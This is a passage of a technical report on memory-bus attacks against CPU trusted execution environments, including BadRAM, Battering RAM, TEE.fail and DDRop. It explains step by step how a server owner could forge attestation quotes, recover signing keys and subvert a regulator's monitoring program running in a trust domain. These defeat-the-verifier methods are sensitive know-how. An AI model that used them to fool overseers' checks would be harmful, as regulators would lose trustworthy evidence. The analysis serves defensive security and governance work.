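The attacker must not be able to tamper with the code that runs the check. A server's owner may control the BIOS, and a malicious BIOS could misreport the size of the memory even if no one has altered a memory module. On recent Xeon processors, Intel runs the check in a separate signed code module that doesn't depend on the BIOS. AMD added its check to boot firmware that AMD controls.

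The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in February 2024 and agreed not to publish it until 10 December. AMD replied that its threat model excluded invasive physical attacks, but that it would fix this one because the attack was cheap and the fix relatively easy. The flaw, CVE-2024-21944, affects the third and fourth generations of EPYC server processors, including Milan and Genoa. AMD requires two updates, one to the platform's start-up firmware and one to the SEV firmware, and distributes them through server manufacturers. It also recommends using memory modules that lock their SPD data.

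The update adds a flag called ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE to the attestation report. A set flag means the check has finished since the last restart and found no aliases. A server without the update leaves the flag at zero, so the fix protects only verifiers who reject reports where it isn't set. An owner who wants to cheat has no reason to install the update voluntarily.

### An alias that appears after start-up

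A check run at start-up cannot detect changes made later. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised this concern about Intel's alias check in conference slides in May 2025, and the BadRAM paper had already warned that a device on the memory bus could hide from such a check. Engineers had built a similar device in 2016, but only for slow DDR3 memory. Much of the same team behind the 2025 slides had built a version for DDR4 servers, called Battering RAM, by the end of September 2025. KU Leuven puts its cost at under 50 euros.

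Battering RAM is an interposer that can change an address on its way to the memory. Suppose the eight-cell module is used again, but with an unmodified SPD chip. While the interposer is inactive, address 001 reaches cell 1 and address 101 reaches cell 5. When the attacker switches it on, it holds the leftmost address wire at 0. If the CPU sends 101, the module receives 001, so both addresses reach cell 1. Cell 5 keeps its contents and becomes reachable again when the attacker switches the interposer off.

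Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the important difference from BadRAM is that the aliases appear after the alias checks have stopped. The module reports its true size, and every address bit works during start-up because the interposer is not yet active. On an updated AMD server, the check therefore passes and the attestation report carries the ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE flag. The flag resets only when the machine restarts, so it stays set after the attacker creates an alias, and a verifier who follows AMD's advice exactly will still accept the report.

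### Different results on SGX and SEV-SNP

The researchers got further on server SGX than on SEV-SNP because the two technologies manage their keys differently. Server SGX encrypts every enclave's memory with the same key, as Johnson and colleagues confirm, so the ciphertext for a given piece of data depends only on its address, whichever enclave wrote it. An attacker can save the ciphertext of a victim's page and put it back when the same address belongs to an enclave that the attacker wrote. The CPU then decrypts the page for the attacker's enclave, which can read it. The attacker can also have their enclave write chosen data, then later put the resulting ciphertext into the victim's page.

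Battering RAM used the shared key to read and write arbitrary plaintext in a victim's enclave. Intel's ownership bit doesn't prevent this, because the accesses come from an enclave. Johnson and colleagues had relied on the start-up check to handle that case, but the check finishes before these accesses occur.

SEV-SNP gives each VM its own key, so an attacker's VM would decrypt a victim's ciphertext to junk. But the Secure Processor still used a single key for all guest contexts. The researchers repeated BadRAM's substitution of the measurement, and an altered VM again passed attestation, this time on servers with AMD's fix installed.

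The SGX attack therefore exposes the secrets of an unmodified enclave, while the attestation attack on SEV-SNP has to begin before the VM starts. That requirement would hinder an intruder who reaches a server already running a customer's work, but not a chip owner, who controls the hypervisor and can restart any VM.

### The vendors' replies, and the limits of the device

AMD responded with a second bulletin, number 3024, dated 30 September 2025. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model and planned no fix. It had said the same of BadRAM, but fixed it anyway. The work each repair would take explains the difference better than the threat model does. A few start-up tests could catch a false module size, but stopping an interposer that can be activated after those tests requires new memory encryption, and so new chips. TechRadar fairly objects that such a cheap device makes it harder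 for the companies to justify leaving physical attacks out of their threat models.

Intel responded similarly. According to the blockchain security company Hacken, Intel's advisory places bus interposers "outside the boundary of protection" of its AES-XTS encryption, and Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel points customers to a newer form of its memory encryption, available on fifth-generation Xeon processors onward, which has a cryptographic integrity mode that adds a MAC to each line.

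The MAC does help against this device. Battering RAM only redirects addresses, so the attacker's software has to do the copying. Software can read and write the data in a line but not the error-correction bits where the CPU keeps the MAC. When the attacker writes old ciphertext back, the CPU stores a newly computed MAC with it, and the victim's next read fails the check. Only a more capable interposer that also restored the old MAC would get past this.

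TDX can use the same MAC, but the main reason the researchers did not break TDX is that their interposer works only with DDR4 memory, and TDX servers use DDR5. DDR5 signals are faster, so it is harder to insert a device between the CPU and the memory module without corrupting them. DDR5 also sends each command and its address in quick succession over a small set of shared wires, so holding one wire at 0 would garble several parts of the message instead of changing one address bit. If someone built a device that worked on DDR5, an alias between two trust domains could still get past the integrity check in TDX's default mode, which has no MAC.

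A verifier can make some use of this limit, because AMD's certificates identify the processor family, and Milan servers use DDR4 while Genoa servers use DDR5. A governance scheme could exclude Battering RAM by refusing reports from the older machines, though this would also exclude a lot of working hardware. The protection would depend on a DDR5 version being hard to build, since the newer processors' encryption has the same weaknesses. A year after Battering RAM, DDRop produced stale data on DDR5 servers by dropping writes, without using aliases.

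## Recovering keys by watching encrypted traffic

BadRAM and Battering RAM change what a protected program reads. An attacker can also steal secrets just by watching the memory bus, because deterministic encryption reveals when the same value returns to the same address. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this to extract attestation keys from Intel servers, first with WireTap on DDR4 memory and later that month with TEE.fail on DDR5. They worked out the keys from the encrypted traffic the CPU produced while signing, without breaking AES or seeing a key in readable form.

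### The one-time number in a signature

Intel and AMD both sign attestation evidence with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm that does arithmetic with points on a curve. The signer holds a private key d, a very large whole number, and publishes a matching public key. The starting point on the curve, G, is public. A computer can quickly calculate kG, the sum of k copies of G, even when k is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG. The public key is dG, so publishing it does not reveal d.

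To sign a message, the signer:

1. picks a random number k, to use once and keep secret;
2. computes the point kG and takes a number r from its horizontal coordinate;
3. hashes the message to get a number h;
4. computes s from the equation below.

s = k^-1 (h + r d) mod n

Here n is a public constant, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. k^-1 is the inverse of k, the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

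Anyone who receives the signature and the message knows r, s, h and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so the signature alone doesn't reveal the key. If someone learns k, however, only d remains, and the equation rearranges to

d = r^-1 (s k - h) mod n

This takes little work, as an example with small numbers shows. Let n = 23, r = 9, h = 4 and k = 5, and let the private key be d = 7. The inverse of 5 modulo 23 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The signer computes 14 × (4 + 9 × 7) = 938, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so s = 18.

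An attacker who knows every value except the private key d first computes s k - h = 18 × 5 - 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The attacker then multiplies 17 by the inverse of 9, which is 18 because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. The product is 18 × 17 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, so d = 7. Real keys have 256 bits or more, but the calculation has the same steps and a computer finishes it at once.

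The attacker also needs the signature values r and s. Intel's server attestation sends them unencrypted inside the quote, as Max He points out in *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, an analysis for the digital-asset security company Safeheron. Attestation for the older client SGX encrypted the quote on its way to the attestation server. The WireTap researchers list encrypting the signature as a possible mitigation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Encryption would help only if the attacker could not get a decrypted copy from anyone, which is hard to ensure when any customer can act as a verifier.

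### Reading k from repeated ciphertext

Signing code works through k one digit at a time, using a small table of precomputed points, because adding G repeatedly would take far too long for a 256-bit k. In the simplest version, each digit is a single bit and the table has two entries, zero for a 0 bit and G for a 1 bit. At each step the code doubles its running total, copies the matching entry into a working buffer, and adds it to the total.

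The number 5 is 101 in binary. The table below shows the three steps, with invented two-character labels in place of the ciphertext that crosses the memory bus when the code uses the buffer.

| Step | Bit of k | Entry in the buffer | Ciphertext on the bus | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | G | 7C | G |
| 2 | 0 | zero | A2 | 2G |
| 3 | 1 | G | 7C | 5G |

The buffer stays at one address, so the same entry always produces the same ciphertext. An observer sees 7C, A2, 7C. If the observer knows that 7C stands for G at this address, they can read the bits as 101, so k is 5. Without that knowledge, they can still tell that the first and third bits match and the second differs, which leaves only 101 and 010.

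He says the researchers learned which ciphertext went with which entry by writing their own enclave, having it write each possible point to a chosen address, and recording the ciphertexts. Because server SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key, the recorded ciphertexts were also valid for Intel's own signing enclave once its buffer occupied that address. They form the "codebook" that Intel had acknowledged someone could build, in this case for values that reveal a key.

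Intel's signing library uses larger digits than the toy example. Each digit lies between -16 and 16, so the dictionary needs 33 entries. A 256-bit k has about 52 such digits, and the attacker looks up each one in turn.

The attacker can't look up the private key d in the same way, because it is a random number and no dictionary of feasible size would contain its ciphertext. The digits of k are just as secret, but the signing code handles them one by one, and each has only 33 possible values.

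### Why constant-time code does not help

Signing code can leak its secrets by running faster when a secret bit is 0, or by fetching a table entry from an address that depends on the key. The standard remedy is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. To pick one entry from a table, for example, it reads every entry and keeps only the one required.

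This is a good defence against an observer who sees only addresses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues put an interposer on a memory module to learn an SGX program's pattern of memory accesses. They relied on the addresses because SGX at that time changed the ciphertext on every write, so the data lines revealed little. The attack would not have recovered any secrets from a program whose memory accesses never depended on them.

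Constant-time code still has to store the selected table entry in memory, and that entry depends on the secret. With deterministic encryption, equal entries written to the same address produce equal ciphertexts, even if the code's timing and memory addresses don't depend on the secret. Reusing a fixed buffer makes the attack easier, because ciphertexts can be compared only when they come from the same address, and the code writes dozens of entries there.

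Some attacks need no dictionary. *CipherGuard* (2025), a paper on compiler-based defences, describes a "collision" attack in which the attacker checks only whether the ciphertext changes. Constant-time code often avoids an "if" by always writing to memory, with a secret bit determining whether it writes a new value or the old one again. The instructions are identical in both cases, but the ciphertext changes only when the value is new, so each write reveals one secret bit.

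The paper lists well-known software open to such attacks, including ECDSA code in the WolfSSL and MbedTLS libraries and the Ed25519 signatures in a version of OpenSSH that Ubuntu adopted. All of it used constant-time algorithms, so the programmers had followed the standards of their field. Those standards assume that an attacker can't tell whether two values in memory are equal, and server memory encryption no longer guarantees this.

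### WireTap, TEE.fail and the cost of watching

Chuang and colleagues trace the earlier $170,000 estimate to Lee and Jung's paper and call such figures "vastly overestimated". They kept their DDR5 equipment under $1,000 mostly by buying outdated instruments second-hand, and they say a hobbyist could build it with simple tools. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's DDR4 equipment also cost less than $1,000. Companies relying on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to sustain at this price.

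| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel systems attacked | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon |
| AMD systems attacked | None | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC |
| Keys taken | The key that signs quotes | The PCK, and keys belonging to individual applications |

The equipment captures only a small part of the machine's memory traffic. Servers divide memory among channels, which are separate connections to the CPU, and Chuang and colleagues could watch only one. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, and each DDR5 module has two channels, so these servers have at least 16.

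One channel is enough because the attacker also controls the operating system, which decides where each page of an enclave sits in physical memory. The researchers worked out which addresses belonged to the channel they were watching and had the system place the signing code's data there. They also had to make the CPU send the data out to memory, since a value that stays in the CPU's internal cache never crosses the bus. To match each ciphertext to a digit of k, they had to pause the enclave at the right moments. SGX deliberately leaves memory placement and scheduling to the operating system, which a server's owner already controls, because encryption was supposed to make that control harmless.

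According to SecurityWeek's report on the WireTap paper, the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes of work on the machine. Accounts of TEE.fail vary more. Schneier repeats a description of it as a "three-minute attack" but doesn't indicate which steps the three minutes include, so the two figures don't show that the later attack is 15 times faster. The difference hardly matters for a chip owner, since nobody will interrupt them.

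TEE.fail recovers enough information from a single quote-signing operation to compute the key, whereas many attacks on ECDSA learn only a few bits of k at a time and have to combine hundreds or thousands of signatures. The owner can then remove the interposer and keep the key, and someone who inspects the server the next day will find only ordinary memory modules.

None of the checks that stopped BadRAM detect a passive interposer. It creates no aliases, so it passes a start-up alias check. It also alters no data, so TDX's ownership bits stay correct, as would the MACs in the integrity mode that Intel recommended after Battering RAM.

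### From one Intel key to any quote

A verifier accepts an Intel quote because a chain of signatures connects it to Intel. He sets out the chain, which has four links:

1. Intel's root key certifies an intermediate key.
2. The intermediate key certifies the PCK of each individual CPU.
3. On the server, an Intel enclave called the provisioning certification enclave uses the PCK to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key.
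4. The quoting enclave uses its attestation key to sign quotes about other enclaves and about TDX virtual machines.

Intel performs the first two steps on its own premises, and the last two happen on the customer's server, in enclaves whose memory traffic crosses the bus. WireTap extracted the attestation key used in the fourth step, and TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which is used in the third.

With the PCK, an attacker no longer needs Intel's quoting enclave. They can generate a new attestation key on any computer, certify it with the PCK as if it belonged to a quoting enclave, and use it to sign a quote of their own. A quote is a data structure with fields such as the measurement, the debug setting and the verifier's random number. The hardware normally supplies the important fields, but an attacker forging a quote can fill them in with any values they choose.

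Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a server is running an approved monitoring program inside TDX. It sends a random number and asks for a quote. The server's owner writes a quote containing that number and the approved program's measurement, marks debug mode as off, and signs it. The regulator finds a valid signature, a chain of genuine Intel certificates, and the correct random number and measurement, even though the program has never run. The computer that signed the quote need not have a TEE. BadRAM's false reports required a real AMD chip to launch a real virtual machine, but Chuang and colleagues write that they can sign "arbitrary SGX or TDX reports".

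A careful verifier also checks whether the machine is fully patched. Each PCK certificate records the security level of the CPU's firmware and microcode. Intel's verification software compares this level with a published list and returns a status, the best of which is "UpToDate". The researchers extracted the keys from machines with that status, so even a verifier who rejects every other status would accept the forgeries. The status shows that a machine has the fixes Intel requires, and Intel has issued none for this attack.

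The forger can't change which CPU the quote appears to come from. *TEE Anchor* explains that the PCK certificate contains an identifier for the CPU, and Intel's signature ties the stolen key to it. A company that claims to run 1,000 separate servers would need 1,000 identifiers, and a verifier who saw the same one on hundreds of quotes would have good reason to be suspicious. *TEE Anchor* also notes that attestation keys change with each security update, so a thief who wants to keep up has to repeat the extraction.

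If Intel learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate. But someone has to report the theft first, and revocation may take time. A cloud company that finds a strange device in one of its servers would presumably report it, but an owner who has extracted the key from their own CPU would not.

### What TEE.fail took from AMD

On AMD machines, this kind of attack originally needed only software, because the hypervisor on earlier SEV-SNP processors could read a guest's ciphertext directly and compare values over time. AMD published guidance in 2022 on reducing the risk, and later added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. Asad and colleagues say that a guest can require the feature, and that older processors, or newer ones with it switched off, remain exposed.

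They also write that the hardware has "closed" the ciphertext side channel. That is right for a hypervisor, which has to read memory through the CPU's memory controller, where AMD can block the request. But the ciphertext still travels from the controller to the memory modules, and an interposer can read it on the way. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Zen 5 processors with Ciphertext Hiding. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while its constant-time ECDSA code ran inside a confidential VM.

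Those keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine. TEE.fail did not extract the key that an AMD chip uses to sign its attestation reports, so the attacker still can't forge an AMD report. The attack on AMD exposes secrets inside a virtual machine that really is running, while the attack on Intel lets someone forge evidence about any software on any computer.

The likely reason is that Intel signs attestations in enclaves, which keep their working data in ordinary server memory, while AMD signs them in its Secure Processor. *TEE Anchor* makes the same distinction, naming SGX and TDX as TEEs whose attestation keys sit in main memory. He's article suggests instead that attestation keys typically stay in a protected slot on the chip, which describes AMD's design better than Intel's.

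This difference protects verifiers less than it might seem to, because they often rely on the public-key hash in a report to tie their network connection to the machine they checked. The owner could launch the declared software in a genuine SEV-SNP virtual machine, recover the matching private key by watching the bus, and use that key to answer the verifier from an unprotected server running different software. The genuine virtual machine could keep running and supply a fresh report whenever the verifier asked for one. This is more work than filling in an Intel quote, because the owner would have to attack each new key that a virtual machine created and keep one genuine virtual machine running. It could still mislead a verifier who treats the key as proof of what is on the other end of the connection.

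AMD's attestation keys have leaked in another way, at least on older chips. Each chip holds a root seed, from which it derives a signing key for each firmware version by hashing repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Firmware at version 3 can therefore compute the values for versions 2 and 1, but would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 4. Someone who has the root seed can derive the key for every version.

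*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how Muyan Shen and Yu Qin extracted this seed from a Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the seed against reading but not properly against writing, and used this weakness to recover the seed. The attack needs no interposer, only the ability to replace the server's firmware, which an owner has. The attacker can then forge reports for any firmware version, so a verifier can't restore trust in a Milan server by requiring the latest update.

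Shen and Qin limit their conclusion to Milan. For an owner of Milan servers, AMD's attestation is now as forgeable as Intel's. On Zen 5, the public evidence shows only that an attacker can steal keys held inside virtual machines by observing the bus.

### BuilderNet and Secret Network

Chuang and colleagues also tried their attacks on working systems, most of them in cryptocurrency. Some are networks that anyone can join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. The machines' operators are strangers who may profit from cheating, which the hardware is supposed to prevent. An AI company under inspection is more like these operators than like a cloud provider guarding its customers' servers.

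BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to keep pending transactions secret from the people who run its servers. It handles millions of dollars each month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract the system's configuration secrets and "frontrun" its users, which means seeing a pending trade and trading ahead of it for profit. The other participants would not detect this.

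Secret Network runs programs on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves. Every node that validates transactions holds the same master key. WireTap reached Secret's data by forging quotes, so that the network accepted the researchers' software as a genuine enclave and gave it the keys. TEE.fail attacked the Secret enclave itself instead of Intel's attestation keys. It recovered a private key that one node used for key exchange, and through it the master key for the whole network, whose tokens were worth about $57 million.

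Moving Intel's attestation keys somewhere safer, as AMD has done with its own, would stop the forged quotes, but this second attack could still expose keys that other software keeps in encrypted memory. In a network where every node shares one secret, a single operator with an interposer could expose it.

The WireTap researchers' attack on Crust, a storage network, is closer to the threat a governance scheme would face. Crust pays operators to store files and relies on SGX to confirm that they do. With a stolen key and a modified enclave, an operator could produce proofs of storage for files that were not there. The operator's aim would be to misreport what the machine was doing, rather than to learn anyone's secrets. Chuang and colleagues did much the same with NVIDIA's GPU attestation, passing its checks while running the work outside any TEE.

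### The vendors' replies

Both chipmakers responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025 and kept physical attacks out of scope, but neither disputed that the attack works. In bulletin 3040, AMD accepted that the researchers had compromised "the confidentiality of encrypted data during runtime".

The researchers tested fifth-generation Xeon processors, but Intel's notice lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected. Those were all the Xeon generations that offered TDX when the notice came out, so a verifier could not avoid this attack by refusing older servers, as it can with Battering RAM. Some users of these systems have since started checking where a server is located before they trust it.

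## Making memory writes disappear

TEE.fail could only record traffic on DDR5 memory, and Battering RAM could change what the CPU read, but only on older DDR4 machines. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an attack that discards some writes to memory so that DDR5 servers read old data. The researchers say it is the first active interposer attack on the DDR5 memory in current cloud servers. According to The Hacker News, they also say it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, since earlier attacks could only read data.

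### A parity error without an alert

Battering RAM's method of holding one address wire at 0 doesn't carry over to DDR5, where commands and addresses share the same wires. De Meulemeester and colleagues call aliasing impractical on this bus and instead interfered with its error handling.

Signals this fast sometimes arrive corrupted, so the memory controller adds a parity bit to each command, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. For example, the command 1011 (real commands are longer) contains three 1s, so the controller adds a parity bit of 1, which makes four. If interference changes the command to 1001, the module counts three 1s, including the parity bit. An odd total means an error, so the module discards the command and sends an alert on a separate wire. The controller can then repeat the command.

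DDRop's interposer deliberately causes such an error during a chosen write, then blocks the alert. The module discards the write, as designed, and the controller continues as if the write had succeeded. The attacker doesn't need to read or change any ciphertext. The old ciphertext stays where the CPU wrote it, along with its ownership bit and any MAC, so it decrypts correctly and passes TDX's integrity checks.

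In the earlier contractor example, the virtual machine writes "ACCESS = REVOKED" on Tuesday and the interposer drops the write. The CPU may still hold the new value in its cache, but once that copy is gone, the next read from memory returns "ACCESS = ALLOWED".

Dropping writes gives an attacker less freedom than Battering RAM did. Battering RAM could save ciphertext and restore it after a later write had replaced it. DDRop has to be active when that write arrives, because it can't undo a write that has already reached memory. An attacker therefore has to know in advance which write matters and when it will happen.

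Academic work on Rowhammer had already used similar hardware. *REFault* (2025), by three researchers who later worked on DDRop, describes a low-cost interposer that alters DDR5 commands in transit. It switched off the regular refresh that keeps memory cells from losing their contents, so that researchers could measure how easily the cells flip. It worked on ordinary desktop modules and did not target confidential VMs.

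DDRop also runs at the memory's normal speed, and its interposer is a compact board of switches that takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the bus so that second-hand lab equipment could keep up, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say made them easier to notice. An inspector could compare the memory's speed with its rating, or a customer could run a speed test from inside a virtual machine, but neither check would reveal DDRop's interposer.

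### TDX's secure page tables

On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to attack page tables and gain control over physical memory. A page table is a list the CPU uses to translate addresses. An entry might map the guest's page 7 to physical page 90, so when the guest reads page 7, the CPU goes to page 90. Anyone who can edit the list can point the guest's page 7 to any physical page.

TDX therefore lets only the TDX module, Intel's trusted firmware, write the final translations. The module keeps them in secure page tables, encrypted with the key of the trust domain they belong to.

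When a trust domain needs another page table, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory to hold it. The TDX module fills the page with empty entries to erase its old contents. DDRop drops those writes, so the page becomes a working page table with the old contents still in it.

The attacker prepares the old contents using a trust domain of their own. In simplified form, with invented page numbers, the attack runs as follows:

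1. The attacker's trust domain owns physical page 50 as ordinary memory. It writes data there that would mean "guest page 7 is in physical page 90" if the CPU read it as a page-table entry.
2. The hypervisor has the trust domain's data moved elsewhere. This frees page 50 but leaves the old ciphertext in it.
3. The hypervisor offers page 50 to the TDX module as a new page table for the same trust domain. The module writes empty entries, and the interposer drops the writes.
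4. The trust domain reads its page 7. The CPU looks in page 50, decrypts the old data, finds the attacker's entry and goes to physical page 90.

The old data decrypts correctly because a trust domain's page tables use the same key as its other private memory, and the address hasn't changed. A page table fills 64 cache lines of eight entries each, so one line that keeps its old contents can supply several false translations.

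With this target, an attacker who controls the hypervisor also knows when to activate the interposer, because the TDX module writes the empty entries when the hypervisor asks for a new table. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the method as "100% deterministic", meaning it works every time. It relies on functions that the hypervisor normally uses to manage protected memory, so it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

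The attacker's trust domain can now reach any physical address, but the CPU still uses that trust domain's own key to encrypt what it writes and decrypt what it reads. The result therefore depends on whose data is at the address and which integrity mode the server uses.

| What the false entry points to | Logical integrity (the default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Another trust domain's data | Reads return junk, and writes corrupt the data | The CPU detects the wrong key |
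| The attacker's own control data | Readable and writable as plaintext | Readable and writable as plaintext |

An attacker can save a victim's ciphertext, overwrite it and restore it exactly without learning what it contains. Suppose the victim's ciphertext is C, and the attacker's key decrypts it to a meaningless value J. Encryption is deterministic, so if the attacker writes J back to the same address under the attacker's key, the CPU produces C again.

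### Switching a victim into debug mode

TDX has a debug mode for developers that lets the hypervisor read or write a trust domain's memory through the TDX module. Production machines run with this mode off. The setting is a single bit in the trust domain's control structure, a block of data that the TDX module keeps in encrypted memory.

The researchers mapped their own trust domain's memory onto the victim's control structure and overwrote the part that holds the debug bit. They couldn't choose the new value, because their write used the wrong key and the victim's key would decrypt it to random-looking noise. But any given bit of noise is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within n attempts is

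1 - (1/2)^n

which is 75% after two attempts and about 99.9% after ten.

Once the bit is on, the hypervisor reads the victim's memory in plaintext through the TDX module. The attacker then restores the control structure's original ciphertext, which turns debug mode off again. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status is unchanged. A later quote will correctly show that debug mode is off but contain no record that the mode was ever on. The hypervisor also decides when the victim runs, so it could pause the victim during the change to prevent it from requesting a quote.

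The researchers demonstrated this only in logical integrity mode. In cryptographic integrity mode, the overwritten line would carry a MAC made with the attacker's key, so the CPU would reject the line when next accessing it with the victim's key.

If a regulator ran a monitoring program in a trust domain on an AI company's server, the company could use this attack to copy any secrets the program held, including the keys it used to sign its findings. The debug interface can also write to memory, so the company could presumably alter the program after it had passed attestation, though the published example only copies memory.

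### Forging a measurement without a stolen key

In the other case study, the attacker launches their own trust domain, with any backdoor they choose, on a server that has no victim. They then make it pass attestation as a different trust domain.

During launch, the TDX module measures the trust domain's initial contents and stores the result in its control structure. This measurement correctly identifies the backdoored software. The attacker then uses a false page-table entry to map the control structure into the trust domain's own memory. The structure is encrypted with that trust domain's key, so the CPU decrypts it on reads and encrypts it correctly on writes. The attacker replaces the measurement with that of the approved software.

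When the trust domain requests an attestation report, the TDX module copies the false measurement into it. Intel's quoting enclave then confirms that the report came from the same CPU and signs it. The attacker doesn't need the PCK or any other signing key because Intel's software signs the false measurement.

A verifier's usual checks don't detect the attack, because the signature and certificates are genuine, the firmware is up to date, and debug mode is off. The backdoored trust domain can put the verifier's random number in the report, along with a hash of its own public key, so the verifier's encrypted connection ends in the backdoored trust domain. TDX also keeps separate measurements of software loaded after launch, but the trust domain's own software supplies these. A verifier trusts them because the launch measurement identifies the software that starts the measuring. If the launch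 measurement is forged, a backdoored trust domain can report whatever later measurements the verifier expects.

Cryptographic integrity mode doesn't prevent this forgery, because the CPU computes a valid MAC for data written with the right key. The researchers report that the attack works in both modes.

BadRAM also replaced a launch measurement in memory, but the attacker first had to launch the approved software on the same machine and save the resulting ciphertext. With DDRop, the attacker can write the measurement as plaintext and only needs to know its value. In a governance scheme, the owner would normally know this value because it identifies the software they agreed to run.

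If a company with many servers forged quotes using DDRop, they could be harder to spot than quotes forged with a stolen PCK. Each DDRop forgery comes from a real TDX server with its own CPU identifier, whereas all quotes signed with one stolen key carry the same identifier. Revoking leaked keys wouldn't help, because no key has leaked.

The attacker has to put an interposer in every server that runs a false trust domain and leave it there while the domain runs, because removing it means shutting the server down. An inspector who opened the case during that time could find it, whereas a TEE.fail attacker can remove the device once they have the key.

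### What DDRop showed on SEV-SNP and server SGX

The results on SEV-SNP and server SGX are narrower. The Hacker News lists both among the systems DDRop works against, and both will accept old ciphertext after a dropped write. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the device can "interfere with" protected virtual machines on both AMD and Intel platforms, but they claim the debug-mode switch and the forged attestation only for TDX.

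The page-table attack doesn't carry over directly to SEV-SNP or SGX. Both leave page tables to the untrusted hypervisor or operating system, then check each translation against a separate record of who owns the page. An attacker who controls the system software can already edit the page tables, so corrupting them gains nothing. The attacker would need to find another write whose loss did comparable damage. On AMD machines, the Reverse Map Table and the guest context are in ordinary memory, and both have been useful to attackers before. But DDRop can only preserve what is already there and can't write ciphertext into them as BadRAM could.

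CacheWarp, an earlier software-only attack on SEV-SNP that academic researchers published in 2023, shows how much damage lost writes can do even without control of page tables. A CPU usually writes new data to its cache first and copies it to memory later. The x86 instruction INVD empties the cache without copying anything, so a malicious hypervisor could run it at a chosen moment to discard the guest's most recent writes. The guest would then continue with the older values in memory. The researchers used this to log in to a protected virtual machine without valid credentials and then gain administrator rights.

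Those results show that losing a write can be enough for an attack, but they depended on losing a particular write at a particular point in a program, so they don't establish that DDRop can do the same on AMD servers. AMD fixed CacheWarp on its third-generation EPYC processors with a microcode update, which was possible because the data was lost inside the CPU. DDRop discards the write after it has left the CPU, so that fix doesn't apply.

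Mior, a software attack that XCA published the same month, on 4 September 2026, is a more immediate problem for AMD's attestation. It also relies on initialising writes that never reach memory, and it lets an attacker forge valid attestation reports. The Secure Processor's start-up checks don't catch it because Mior reroutes the processor's reads along with its writes. DDRop's weaker result on AMD therefore gives little assurance to a verifier whose server is still vulnerable to Mior, although fixing Mior wouldn't require new memory encryption.

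### What the attack costs and what it assumes

De Meulemeester and colleagues put the materials for one complete device at $159 when building ten, excluding assembly labour and research and development. Others would have less research and development to pay for, because the team has released its board designs, firmware and attack code. Materials for 1,000 devices, one per server, would cost about $159,000, a small sum for a company that owns that many AI servers.

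The attacker needs control of the system software, including the BIOS, and brief physical access to install the device. A chip owner already has both.

The researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. Both companies had already placed physical attacks on the memory bus out of scope, so their guarantees would not cover it.

After Battering RAM, Intel advised customers to use cryptographic integrity. This blocks DDRop's published attack on a victim's debug setting, which helps a customer whose virtual machine runs on someone else's server. But a company can still forge the measurement of a trust domain that it launched itself, so cryptographic integrity doesn't help a regulator checking the company's own servers.

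## How an NVIDIA GPU is joined to a confidential virtual machine

The attacks described so far break the protection of confidential VMs on the host CPU. NVIDIA extended this kind of protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and has kept it in Blackwell and Rubin. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's protection needs a confidential VM on the CPU. The program that sends the GPU its data and instructions runs on the CPU, so model weights and prompts are unencrypted in the CPU's memory before they reach the GPU.

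Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to include an accelerator (a chip such as a GPU that speeds up AI calculations) in a TEE. An accelerator with native support has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. One without native support can only be attached to an enclave on the CPU, and the hardware or hypervisor must block everything else from accessing it. Data reaches this second kind of accelerator unencrypted, which the paper calls "not airtight", and the accelerator gives a verifier no signed evidence of its own.

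An accelerator with native TEE support can still depend on the host for security. In a single-TEE design, only the accelerator can decrypt the data and the CPU passes along ciphertext, so someone tapping the host's memory bus would learn little. In a two-TEE design, software on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so the CPU needs a TEE too. NVIDIA's GPUs have native support but normally use the two-TEE design, so attacks on host memory matter for them.

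### How the GPU starts

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Unlike Intel's PCK, the GPU's key never crosses the host's memory bus, so an interposer there can't capture it.

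The server's administrator chooses whether the GPU runs in confidential mode, and the choice takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU then starts several small processors in turn. Gu and colleagues give this order:

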